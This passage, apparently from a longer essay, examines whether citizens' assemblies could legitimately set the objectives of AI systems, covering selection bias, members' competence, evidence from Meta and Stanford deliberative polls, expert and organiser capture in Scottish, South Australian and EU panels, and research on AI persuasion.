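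Quotas cannot correct differences between volunteers and the public that nobody measured. Suppose half of all adults want a feed with no ranking at all and the other half are content with ranking. If 2% of the first group and 6% of the second accept an invitation, three-quarters of the volunteers will be content with ranking. Quotas for age, gender and education will barely change this unless the two groups also differ in those respects. A larger assembly will not help, because 400 members drawn from this pool would be as one-sided as 40.

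Organisers could set a quota for the opinion itself, as Climate Assembly UK did for views on climate change. They would have to think of the opinion in advance, know how common it is, and trust what volunteers tell them, even though claiming a rare opinion can greatly improve someone's chance of a seat. Comparing volunteers with the public can at least reveal a problem. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) studied the members of an Austrian assembly on wealth inequality alongside volunteers who were not selected and a separate sample of the population.

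### The case against claiming representativeness

Spada and Peixoto argue that advocates should stop defending assemblies as representative of the population. Even a truly random sample of 40 people is imprecise. If 60% of the public supports a policy, support in the sample will usually be between 45% and 75%, even before any discussion.

Deliberation adds another source of error. Members influence one another, so a second assembly given the same question might reach a different answer. To estimate what the whole public would conclude, organisers would have to run many independent assemblies and combine the results. Spada and Peixoto knew of no one who had done this. Combining the results would be hard if each assembly wrote its own proposals, and refusals to take part could still bias every assembly in the same direction.

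*How representative is it really?* is an exchange of letters in which Kyle Redman debates with Spada and Peixoto whether a high voting threshold solves the problem of unrepresentative samples. Redman, who designs and runs assemblies, requires at least 80% support for a proposal, so even a large sampling error is unlikely to turn a minority view into a recommendation. Spada and Peixoto answer that high thresholds favour the status quo, and that people missing from the room might have changed the minds of those present.

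The threshold protects against an unlucky draw, but much less against uneven refusals. In the example of the unranked feed, half the public was content with ranking, compared with three-quarters of the volunteers. An assembly drawn from those volunteers would start only five percentage points short of the 80% needed to recommend keeping ranking.

Redman also wants to get more people to accept invitations by paying members more, and proposed 3,000 Australian dollars for eight weekend meetings on housing. He concedes that strong claims are hard to justify and calls assemblies "broadly representative – just not statistically representative". He thinks they still represent the public better than traditional consultations do. Spada and Peixoto doubt this comparison is fair, because assemblies spend far more on recruitment. The only study they knew of that compared similar processes found little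 difference in inclusiveness between random and open invitations.

They do see a stronger argument for random selection, which is that it makes a discussion harder for an organised group to take over. When the Obama White House let the public submit questions and vote on them online, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana, after a campaign by a group that favoured it. Advertisers, political campaigns and people who post for a living would have similar reasons to flood an open consultation about a social media feed. A lottery gives them little chance of filling the assembly with their supporters, even if its members don't exactly represent the public.

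An assembly may win less public trust if its membership is biased. Germann (2024), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, ran a survey experiment with 1,308 people. They saw a decision as considerably more legitimate when an assembly was involved, but even a minor bias in its membership removed a substantial part of that gain, and a larger bias could remove all of it.

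### Whose feed is it?

Quotas have to match some population, and for a global feed the right one isn't obvious. Suppose a platform must decide how strongly to demote unverified rumours about crime. In one country, such rumours have led to attacks on a minority, and few members of that minority use the platform.

The simplest choice is to invite users. The company already has a list of accounts, which may include people whom official registers miss. But some accounts are fake or duplicates, and a draw from the list would leave out most of the minority under attack.

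A national assembly could draw on a population register and include people who do not use the platform. This would suit a platform that sets the weight on rumours separately for each country. The American assembly proposed earlier would likewise decide only on political advertisements shown in the United States. But if one weight applies everywhere, the citizens of a single country would be choosing it for the rest of the world.

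Inviting everyone affected would best fit the reason for holding an assembly, but no list of these people exists. Who is affected also depends partly on the decision, since a weaker penalty on rumours would put more people at risk. Organisers could approximate the group by inviting people based on where they live. Spada and Peixoto mention a global assembly whose organisers used satellite imagery to distribute invitations at random, which can reach people without accounts.

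A worldwide draw can also leave out whole countries. A country with 0.5% of the world's population would have no member in a randomly drawn 100-seat assembly about 61% of the time. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for standing assemblies, which is to represent smaller groups across a series of panels when they cannot have a seat on each one. Even with purely random draws, the same country would be absent from five panels in a row only about 8% of the time. But the panel that set the weight on rumours might still have no member from that country.

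It therefore makes sense to draw members from the population the decision covers. A national assembly can set a weight for its own country if it includes non-users, but members should be drawn from around the world to set a worldwide default. Neither arrangement fully deals with posts that cross borders.

### Should claimants have extra seats?

A city's benefits system has clearer boundaries, but it affects some residents more than others. Suppose 5% of adults claim a benefit, and an assembly of 40 must decide how many honest claimants may be made to wait for their money to catch one more false claim. Proportional quotas would give claimants two seats. If members talked in five groups of eight, at least three groups would have no claimant. With ten seats, claimants could have two members in every group.

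Gąsiorowska notes that theorists disagree about giving minorities more than their share of seats. Supporters say it brings more perspectives into the discussion, while critics think it can make the assembly's judgement worse. The practice also makes people's chances of selection less equal. *Rethinking Representation and Diversity in Deliberative Minipublics* (Steel, Bolduc and colleagues, 2020) argues that representativeness and diversity can conflict, so organisers should recruit according to an assembly's purpose. In Vancouver, for example, organisers of a 2014 assembly on neighbourhood planning reserved seats for renters because an earlier process had failed to recruit them.

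Extra seats for claimants affect the vote as well as the discussion. If a recommendation needs 80% support, 32 of the 40 members must agree, so ten claimants voting together could block it, while two could not. Other residents, who pay for the benefit and may lose services if fraud grows, could reasonably object. The city could restore the proportions by giving claimants' votes less weight, but members would then no longer have equal votes. It would be simpler to publish the votes of claimants and other members separately, so everyone could see whether the two groups agreed.

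The case for extra seats is strongest when the question depends on what it is like to wait for money or face a false accusation, and weaker when the assembly is deciding how much the city should spend. Elstub and Khoban (2023) take seriously the criticism that assemblies can worsen inequalities for people a policy harms, but they think the problem is manageable if assemblies have proper links to other democratic institutions and a secure place in law.

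The city would need suitable alternates for the reserved seats, because claimants with insecure housing may be more likely to drop out. Its list of current claimants would also omit people who gave up claiming because of the checks, and they may know most about the harm the checks can do.

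## Whether members can judge the question

An assembly can match the population perfectly and still decide badly if its members do not understand the options. Whether ordinary people are competent to judge an AI system's objective depends partly on what competence means. It could mean learning the relevant facts, weighing one goal sensibly against another, or reaching decisions that still look right a year later. A member can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a member could learn exactly how software selects benefit claims for fraud checks and still give the same answer whether the software delays three honest claimants or three hundred for each extra false claim it catches.

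### What would count as evidence

Researchers can test factual learning by giving members the same quiz before and after the event. They should also give it to a control group of similar people who do not take part, because scores can rise when people follow the news or see the same questions twice. Even with a control group, researchers can mistake guessing for learning. Suppose 40 of 100 members tick "don't know" on a question at the start, and after a weekend of discussion feel confident enough to pick one of four answers at random. About ten will be right, so the share of correct answers rises by about ten points although nobody has learned anything.

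A test of trade-offs has to check whether members respond to the size of a loss. Organisers could ask half the members to suppose that catching one more false claim delays 5 honest claimants, and the other half to suppose that it delays 39. If both halves want the same number of checks, they are probably ignoring the harm to honest claimants. Asking members whether they agree with each proposal separately is a much weaker test, because people can agree with two proposals that conflict.

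Researchers have to wait to find out whether an assembly's decisions hold up. They can later ask members whether they still agree with their decisions, check whether the expected consequences followed, or put the same question to a second assembly.

Researchers also study the quality of the discussion itself. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes several aspects of it, including whether participants give reasons and rely on trustworthy information. Good discussion makes a good decision more likely, but a group can exchange reasons politely and still get the answer wrong.

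### What deliberation usually does

Research on such assemblies is broadly favourable. *From Clicks to Consensus* summarises it as showing that members deliberate well, can overcome polarisation, and are hard to manipulate through the way elites frame an issue.

Deliberation has a modest effect on opinion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) brings together four large American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants. The polls covered taxes and benefits, energy, voting rules and AI chatbots. After deliberation, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This suggests that people listened to one another, but it does not show that they moved towards a better answer.

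Members seem to reason better when they have more time. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, a 2025 comparison of 22 deliberative bodies, found that members' reasoning improved significantly when organisers began with group-building activities and then allowed a long period of deliberation. That favours a citizens' assembly lasting many days over a deliberative poll lasting a weekend, although 22 cases allow only rough comparisons. Meeting in person may also matter. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* points out that the evidence that moderated discussion reduces polarisation comes from face-to-face meetings, whereas Stanford's forums on AI take place by video.

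Much less is known about whether the effects last. According to the review *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, earlier research surveyed members before the event and just afterwards, so it shows short-term changes. Some evidence suggests that non-members benefit too. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (2025) analysed survey experiments around 13 real bodies, with more than 10,000 respondents, and found that advisory bodies increased voters' knowledge of policy. The gains were fairly even across groups but slightly smaller for racial and ethnic minorities and for people in some income brackets. The experiments did not measure how well the members themselves had judged.

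### Meta's forum on chatbots

The most detailed evidence about AI comes from deliberative polls run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, several of them with Meta. In October 2023 the lab and Meta asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). Participants received briefing materials and spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals in small groups, with software managing the queue of speakers. They also questioned panels of experts. A control group of another 1,108 people answered the surveys before and after but received no briefing and joined no discussion.

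One of the clearest changes was in support for chatbots that use people's past conversations without informing them. American participants' average rating of this idea fell from 5.11 to 4.15 on a scale from 0 to 10. The control group's rating also fell by almost 0.4, so the researchers could attribute a drop of about 0.6 to the forum. The drop relative to the control group was larger in Brazil, at 1.15 points. In Germany, the largest change relative to the control group was a 1.01-point rise in support for chatbots that rely mainly on sources from the user's own country.

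Most opinions moved much less. Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of the four countries, and 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant. If the forum had had no effect, about seven would have been significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Deliberation therefore changed some minds, but in roughly four-fifths of the comparisons the researchers found no significant difference between participants and people who had not taken part.

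Chang and colleagues also find the unchanged opinions noteworthy, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable, but it means that neither changing an opinion nor keeping it is evidence of good judgement by itself.

The control group was also an imperfect match. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of those assigned to the control group completed the final survey, so the participants may have been keener from the start. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began.

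After deliberating, 70.6% of the Americans surveyed supported letting chatbots use a person's online activity to personalise their answers, with that person's permission. But 64.6% agreed that chatbots should prioritise standardised answers that do not rely on user data, so at least 35% supported both proposals. They may have wanted standardised answers by default and personalisation on request, which would be a sensible policy. They may also have liked the sound of each proposal without noticing the trade-off between them. The survey asked for separate ratings, so its results fit either explanation.

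### What participants learned about AI

The 2023 forum included a five-question quiz. So did a smaller forum that Meta and Stanford held in November 2025 on AI wearables, such as glasses that can record what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports results for the later forum's 319 American participants. The table gives the percentage of Americans who answered correctly on the three most comparable topics.

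| Topic | 2023 before | 2023 after | 2025 before | 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What "hallucinations" are | 34.0 | 49.6 | 38.4 | 55.0 |
| How chatbots work (2023) or AI models learn (2025) | 29.5 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 47.2 |
| What data large language models use | 19.5 | 24.4 | 12.0 | 13.4 |

In both years, participants learned the term for the false statements that chatbots sometimes produce much more readily than they learned how the technology works. Results elsewhere in 2023 were uneven. Germans improved by 13.6 points on the data question, while Brazilians did slightly worse than before on the question about how chatbots work.

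Neither report compares these scores with a control group's, so some of the improvement may come from repeated testing. In 2023, on questions with one right answer, correct answers rose as "don't know" answers fell. Chang and colleagues infer that people were gaining new knowledge, not necessarily correcting false beliefs. Some people may also have become more willing to guess.

How much the gaps matter depends on the decision. The largest gain in 2025, from 51% to 79%, was on the meaning of "frontier AI". Knowing that term hardly helps members decide whether people may use camera glasses to film strangers on a bus. The data question would matter a great deal to an assembly deciding which personal records a company may use for training, and almost nine in ten participants still got it wrong.

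Opinions about the glasses themselves changed. Opposition to glasses that constantly monitor their surroundings and automatically choose what to capture rose from 55% to 73%. Support for them fell by only two points, so most of the net rise in opposition came from people who had earlier given no opinion or a middling one. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%. The Stanford report again compares participants with a control group only on their views before the event, so these are before-and-after changes with no control group comparison.

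### Forums on agents and on AI law

In October 2024 Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes the event as five independent deliberations and also reports a control group of 1,033.

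*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the lab's parent centre at Stanford, reports that participants wanted agents to ask before remembering their preferences and to be open about the tasks they complete. After deliberation, fewer people agreed that proactive agents are intrusive, and more agreed that agents help people become more creative. The organisers also measured knowledge, and found that participants understood some facts about AI better afterwards but still struggled with more technical matters, including hallucinations, the topic on which Americans had improved most in 2023.

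*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the industry-wide forum of November 2025, in which 503 people from the United States and India deliberated about AI agents. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were more open to those uses if a person had to approve the final action. They also preferred an agent that asks about a user's cultural norms to one that guesses. Stanford's announcement and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* both present these conclusions in words, and neither says how many people changed their minds or whether participants took a knowledge test. The conclusions therefore describe what participants thought after deliberating, but don't show whether deliberation changed their views.

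Stanford planned a larger forum for 2026. A seminar notice on Stanford's *Information Technology* page describes a 2026 industry-wide forum as recently completed, but links to the results from November 2025.

The remaining poll dealt with AI closer to the kind used in public services. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab consulted 202 people across the United States and 52 from Colorado in October 2025 about Colorado's law on AI systems that make predictions and decisions about people. The topics included AI in workplaces, health care and housing, and the legal duties of the companies that build and use it. The lab compared the results with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. Its announcement does not report which opinions changed or mention a test of knowledge. The Colorado group was also too small to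 detect any but large changes. If half of its 52 members supported a rule, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, even for a perfectly random sample.

### Learning or persuasion?

Participants in Meta's forums almost always leave with a better opinion of AI. The table gives the percentage who thought AI has a positive impact on their lives.

| Forum | Country | Before | After |
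|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chatbots | Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| | Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| | Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 |
| | United States | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| 2024, agents | Nigeria | 77.2 | 88.7 |
| | Turkey | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| | Saudi Arabia | 75.5 | 83.9 |
| | India | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| | South Africa | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| 2025, wearables | United States | 38.2 | 47.2 |

All ten groups moved in the direction that an AI company would welcome. One explanation is that people fear the unfamiliar, and became less fearful as they learned. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation. It reports a deliberative poll, with a control group, on using AI to resettle refugees, help people on welfare into work and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses.

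A sceptic would answer that participants had spent a weekend with material prepared for a company that sells AI. Meta develops the briefings with Stanford and other outside experts, and an advisory committee vets them, but accurate facts can still be selected to favour one side. A control group that receives no briefing can show that the event changed people's minds, but not whether the briefing was slanted, because an informative briefing would change them too. Participants also learned rather little about how AI works, so technical understanding is unlikely to explain much of the new optimism. Some of it may come from using the products. In the 2023 forum, the share of Americans who had tried ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys.

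The answers to more specific questions suggest that participants were not simply persuaded. In 2023, American participants became more positive about AI, but their agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data also rose by nearly 12 points. In 2025, American participants again became more positive about AI, but also much more opposed to glasses that record on their own initiative. If they had only adopted the sponsor's enthusiasm, they probably would not have become stricter about its products. The general rise in optimism is harder to interpret, because participants gave nothing up by agreeing that AI is good for them.

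An experiment with chatbots shows why one cannot tell from the direction of an opinion change whether people learned or were persuaded. Hewitt and colleagues assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six AI models about either a policy topic or, as a control, travel. The policy topics came from the four deliberative polls, including the American part of Meta's 2023 forum. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average and tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while the travel conversations showed no such pattern.

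Hewitt and colleagues treat deliberative polling as a standard of legitimate influence, so they count the similar changes in the chatbots' favour. The comparison also raises a question about the polls, because a chatbot produced some of the same changes in ten minutes, without fellow citizens or opposing experts. Both methods may have supplied the same useful information, or both may have leaned the same way. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that very different processes can produce similar changes. Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not change the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that talking to people who disagree adds something that information alone does not.

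A better experiment would randomly assign each participant a briefing written by either the sponsor's experts or the sponsor's critics, with both checked for accuracy. Half of each group would only read, and the other half would also discuss the subject and question experts from both sides. Suppose 50% of participants initially think that AI is good for them. If the figure rises to 65% among those who only read the sponsor's briefing and falls to 40% among those who only read the critics', then whoever writes the briefing can steer opinion. Deliberation has largely corrected for the slant if both figures end up near 55% among those who also took part in discussion, but not if they stay at 65% and 40%.

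The quiz should include facts awkward for the sponsor. A survey six months later would show which changes had lasted. Detecting a ten-percentage-point difference between the two briefings would take about 400 people for each, and more if they talked in groups, because group members influence one another. The 2023 forum had almost 1,600 people across its four countries.

Even well-founded opinions can go out of date. Before deliberating, 50% of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38% in 2025. The samples contained different people, so they do not show whether anyone's opinion lasted. But the difference is more than twice the change the 2023 forum produced, and a company still relying on that forum's answers in 2025 might have misjudged the public.

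### Foreseeing what a system will do

To set an objective, members must also foresee what a system will do when it optimises for their chosen goal, and how people will respond. Suppose members want a feed to encourage conversation, so they agree to reward replies. X's 2023 formula did this by giving a reply far more weight than a retweet. But a post that insults half its readers may get more replies than one that explains a new bus timetable, which gives people who write for a living a reason to provoke their readers. Members who don't foresee this can understand the value they want to promote and still choose an objective that works against it.

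The quizzes in the chatbot and wearables forums asked about definitions, uses, challenges, training data and how the technology works, but not about what would happen if a system pursued a particular goal. The proposals mostly concerned permissions and defaults, such as whether a chatbot may use past conversations. The consequences of such rules are easier to imagine than those of a weight in a ranking formula.

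A platform could run the missing test using records of past experiments on its recommender. It could describe 20 of the changes it tried to a group of members, without the results, and ask them to pick what happened in each case from four possible outcomes. One question might ask whether giving replies more weight led to more posts from friends, more news, more arguments or no clear change. Random guessing would get about five right. The platform should give the same test to its engineers and to people who had received no briefing. An outsider would need to choose the 20 changes, because the platform could select ones that its own staff were likely to get right.

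Assembly members do not have to be perfect forecasters to deserve a say, so their score should be compared with the engineers' score. If the engineers got 9 right and the members 8, a lack of foresight would be a poor reason to leave the decision with the company. If the engineers got 16 and the members 6, members should not set weights based on their own predictions. They could still choose between outcomes that specialists had forecast, as the respondents in the heart transplant study did, but their judgement would then be only as good as those forecasts.

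## Influence of experts and organisers

Assembly members depend on other people for most of what they learn about the subject, so some outside influence is unavoidable, and much of it is welcome. The third premise holds only if the final judgement is still the members' own.

Suppose an assembly is deciding how many honest claimants may have their benefits delayed for each extra false claim that officials catch. Most members favour a limit of 20. A statistician tells them that this limit would let through £2 million of fraud a year, and they raise it to 40. Her influence is legitimate if members can say what changed their minds, ask how she reached the figure and put it to someone who doubts it. But suppose the organisers never invited another statistician, who puts the loss at £300,000. Members can still say what changed their minds, but they have no good way to check the figure, and the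 organisers have largely set the limit by choosing who speaks.

An assembly is captured when experts, organisers or interested parties control its conclusions instead of its members. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the organisers may have invited the statistician they knew. Capture is a matter of degree, because members who heard both statisticians might have settled on 30.

### Where influence enters

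Outsiders can steer an assembly through the choice of witnesses, the briefing material, the facilitation and the drafting. The witnesses probably matter most. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) cites research finding that the information members receive influences their opinions most.

Roberts and colleagues studied three citizens' juries on wind farms, which met in Scottish towns in 2013 and 2014 and had a total of 47 members. A stewarding board proposed the witnesses. The organisers approached 25 people to find seven witnesses, all men. One of the seven was a member of the board, chosen because the organisers could find nobody else. Most of those who declined had other commitments. The organisers paid only expenses, so people with strong views or a professional interest had the most reason to come. An assembly's evidence can therefore be lopsided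 even if nobody tries to slant it.

Each jury heard two witnesses in favour of wind farms, two against, and a "neutral" one who explained the background. Jurors and other witnesses doubted his neutrality, and one complaint was that nobody was there to cross-examine him. The same problem could easily arise in an assembly on a social media feed. The person best able to explain how the feed works is likely to be one of the company's engineers, and members may take the explanation as background rather than one side's case.

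The Scottish organisers wrote a briefing handbook under the board's supervision, but the witnesses decided what to put in their own talks. The organisers asked to see their slides in advance, but none of the seven witnesses sent any. Three witnesses later suggested that the organisers should have screened the evidence. Screening would catch some false claims, but it would also give organisers another way to influence what members hear. The Scottish organisers could already influence this on the second day, when no witnesses attended and two organisers acted as "information officers" who could correct misunderstandings.

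Facilitators influence an assembly by deciding who speaks next and which remarks go up on the board. The influence of drafters is less visible. If one group writes "stop ranking posts by predicted anger" and another writes "tell us how ranking works", a drafter who merges them into "make ranking more transparent" has dropped the more demanding proposal, and tired members may approve the result. Specialists can also alter a proposal while putting it into legal language, which lawyers were asked to do for the French climate convention.

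Sometimes one contractor works at all of these points. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that runs citizens' panels, reports that it and its partners set up and coordinated an expert committee for the European Commission's panels and also facilitated some of the panels. *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience* describes the consultancy's roles in a later panel, which include designing the method, moderating, and helping to draft the recommendations. This arrangement is efficient and is not evidence of abuse, but it leaves fewer independent people to notice problems.

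### How much witnesses sway members

In *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?*, Newig reviewed 92 empirical studies and found substantial evidence that experts influence what members recommend. He does not consider this a problem in itself. The influence was stronger when time was short, the subject was highly technical, or organisers chose experts secretly or from too narrow a range. Where members had plenty of time, competing experts and neutral facilitators, they consistently showed they could reinterpret what experts told them and judge for themselves. An assembly on a ranking formula will always have a technical subject, so its organisers would need to be especially careful about the time allowed, the choice of experts and the facilitation.

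An experiment in Finland in March 2021 varied the order in which participants heard from experts. Seventy people met online for a weekend to discuss COVID-19 restrictions. Half questioned two health experts on the first day and a lawyer and a social scientist on the second, while the other half met the same experts in reverse order. Those who began with the health experts became more supportive of binding orders instead of recommendations, but the shift disappeared after they heard the other pair. By the end, the order of the hearings had made no systematic difference. This suggests that opposing experts can cancel out each other's influence, although groups of 35 are too small to rule out a moderate effect of order. The experiment also did not test what happens when organisers leave one side out.

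Members can question experts rigorously. Several of the Scottish witnesses doubted that jurors could follow the material, and one felt he had to "dumb down" his talk. Yet several said they had not expected such demanding and adversarial questioning. Roberts and colleagues take the questioning as a sign that jurors were actively scrutinising the evidence. But jurors could only question the people the organisers had managed to recruit.

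In 2016, a jury of 350 people in South Australia considered whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste. The jurors chose their own witnesses, but a critic still called the result biased. *Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury* (Manning, 2016) describes the selection. A group of 12 organisations, five opposed to the plan and a couple in favour, supplied 160 names with short biographies. Jurors added 40 names without biographies, and late on the second day each juror got five stickers to place on a wall of all 200 names. They chose no economist who could explain the financial case for the plan. The organiser then added two speakers to restore some balance, but by Manning's account one of them, an economist, had 12 minutes, while opposing economists had more than 100 over the day.

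Two-thirds of the jurors opposed the plan under any circumstances, as World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports. Manning, a witness who wanted the state to keep investigating the plan, bases much of his account on conversations with jurors and others involved. He suspects that opponents of nuclear power were more willing to give up three weekends. If he is right, the jury leaned against the plan before any expert spoke, and letting members choose the witnesses made the imbalance worse.

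### The European panels on virtual worlds and AI

In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) make the most detailed charge of capture in technology policy. They observed two panels, both organised by Missions Publiques with partners. The European Commission's panel on virtual worlds brought together 150 people from across the EU for three weekends in early 2023, one of them online, and produced 23 recommendations. The Belgian presidency of the Council of the EU convened 60 Belgians for three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI, and they wrote nine "key messages".

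Both researchers attended every session, though in Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking working groups. They took field notes, interviewed organisers, talked with facilitators and members, grouped the recommendations by theme, and catalogued the experts by employer and sector. For each panel, they then examined how organisers presented the subject (framing), how members worked (process), and what members produced and where it went (outcome).

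Petit and Oleart report that organisers treated the growth of both technologies as inevitable. The information kit on virtual worlds listed trying on clothes while shopping online as its first example of a benefit, before medicine and education. Experts said little about who owns the technology or how much energy it uses. The Belgian organisers gave members no initial briefing but circulated a list of books, films and television series, which included the dystopian series *Black Mirror*, a book by the president of Microsoft and another by the head of its AI division.

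Members of the virtual worlds panel submitted questions to a committee of experts early on, but got answers only at the end of the first weekend, alongside comic answers from an improvisational theatre troupe. In the last working group session, one member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse. At another session, a director from the carmaker Renault spoke as an expert, and organisers played a promotional video about the company's "industrial metaverse" without offering a critical view. In Belgium, a member remarked that speakers on defence often mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in warfare. A moderator cut the member off and moved on, though the expert later briefly acknowledged the point.

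Petit and Oleart also report that the Belgian organisers thought members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, and changed the experts for the last one to "re-balance" members' views. In total, more than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Trade unions and critical digital rights groups were absent.

More than a quarter of the recommendations on virtual worlds concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market. Only one mentioned penalties for companies, and only one called for binding legislation. The Commission's policy paper that July cited the panel mainly where it supported the Commission's arguments. The Belgian messages often mentioned risks, but their "visions" for the future stressed European leadership, private investment and partnerships between government and business.

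Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", which means appearing to involve the public without seriously considering what it says. They argue that large technology companies had already shaped EU policy by lobbying, and that the panels then made this policy look democratic.

### Does agreement with policy show capture?

Petit and Oleart concede that a panel's agreement with existing policy is not a problem in itself. People might favour investment in AI because they want jobs or better hospitals. Evidence that companies lobbied the Commission doesn't show how the panel's members reached their views, because it concerns only how the policy came about. Only a little over a quarter of the recommendations concerned innovation and jobs.

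The incidents are better evidence, though some are stronger than others. The Renault video gave members a one-sided source that they could not easily check. In the interruption, a moderator decided what members could discuss, but this happened only once and concerned a point some way from the panel's main conclusions. The change of experts is the most serious, because an organiser who brings in new experts whenever members become too critical is steering them towards a conclusion. The organiser in South Australia also added speakers late in the process, but it was responding to an imbalance among the witnesses. If Petit and Oleart are right, the Belgian organisers were responding to the members' opinions, even though no expert had directly attacked AI.

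Petit and Oleart did not measure opinions before and after the last session, so they do not show that the new experts changed anyone's mind. A record of the drafts would help show who changed the recommendations. If half the Belgian working groups had asked for a tax on AI companies, and the demand had disappeared after a facilitator merged their texts, that would be strong evidence of capture. If members had dropped the tax themselves after arguing about it, the same final text would reflect their own judgement.

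The organisers describe the Belgian panel very differently. Press Club Brussels quotes Hendrik Van De Velde, who coordinated the presidency, as saying that "society must be heard" on AI and that the panel was the ideal way to involve citizens. In Mehr Demokratie's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, a member says that participants thought about under-represented groups as well as their own interests. These statements defend the panel's purpose and spirit but do not address the change of experts. Members might also be sincere and enthusiastic without noticing that somebody had narrowed their choices.

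The panel's own report is better evidence against one part of the criticism. Petit and Oleart say that the visions paid little attention to social and environmental effects. Yet the nine messages in the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) include one on economic power relations and one on the environment, including AI's ecological footprint. The message on power matters more here, because climate was one of the working groups' themes, while Petit and Oleart argue that the choice of experts left out people who might have drawn attention to power. The headings do not show how far members pursued either subject, but the one on power counts against the idea that the organisers fully controlled the result.

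Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Assessing the European Citizens' Panels* (2023), which covered the virtual worlds panel and two others, was more hopeful about the format, citing its "huge potential" but calling for greater ambition. On the evidence so far, the Belgian organisers probably influenced their panel more than they should have, but the charge that they determined its conclusions remains unproven.

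### Do lotteries resist capture?

Supporters of sortition argue that a lottery makes it harder for interest groups to capture an assembly. Politicians need money for campaigns and want to keep their seats, so they have reasons to please donors and party leaders. Assembly members have no campaign to fund and serve only briefly. An interest group also cannot cultivate them for years beforehand, because nobody knows who they will be.

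The political scientist Samuel Bagg defends a modest version of this argument in *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont and colleagues, 2023). He thinks random selection can block some ways of gaining influence even when an assembly is too small to be representative, but he expects powerful interests to find others if a small group of citizens gains real power. Members might be easier to influence than politicians because they have no ties to broader social groups. For example, a new member of parliament can ask their party or a trade union what is wrong with a company's proposal, but an assembly member may have only the organisers to ask.

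Organisers also lack the members' independence. A company that wants a lenient rule for its feed can find out which few firms run assemblies, though it cannot know which 40 people the lottery will pick next year. Those firms want further contracts and may avoid upsetting the bodies that award them. They can also have interests in the subject. Petit and Oleart report that Missions Publiques had lobbied the Commission's communication department for a panel on technology before the Commission chose virtual worlds as the topic.

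Bagg would remedy this by giving members real power over a narrow task, such as oversight, because a simple task is harder to manipulate than writing laws. For example, a platform's assembly might check whether the company had kept its promise to show less clickbait, without redesigning the whole ranking system. Members would then depend less on experts, but the company that made the promise would decide more of the objective.

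### AI tools as a source of influence

Organisers have begun to use software for some of this work. Stanford's forums use it to manage discussions, and the Belgian organisers tried AI transcription in some working groups, without success. Language models can also summarise discussions, draft statements for a group to consider and answer members' questions. A summary that turns "no ranking" into "clearer ranking" has the same effect as a human drafter's mistake, but one tool could repeat the error in every group.

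A chatbot that advises members raises a further concern, because AI is now very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They raised support by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems beat them by a further 4.6 points.

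Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims persuaded more, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

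Influence on members is legitimate only if they check their reasons, and a member who asks a chatbot about a ranking rule and gets 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check most of them. The persuasive effect fades, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later. But an assembly may vote within days of the conversation, and its recommendation still stands after the effect has faded.

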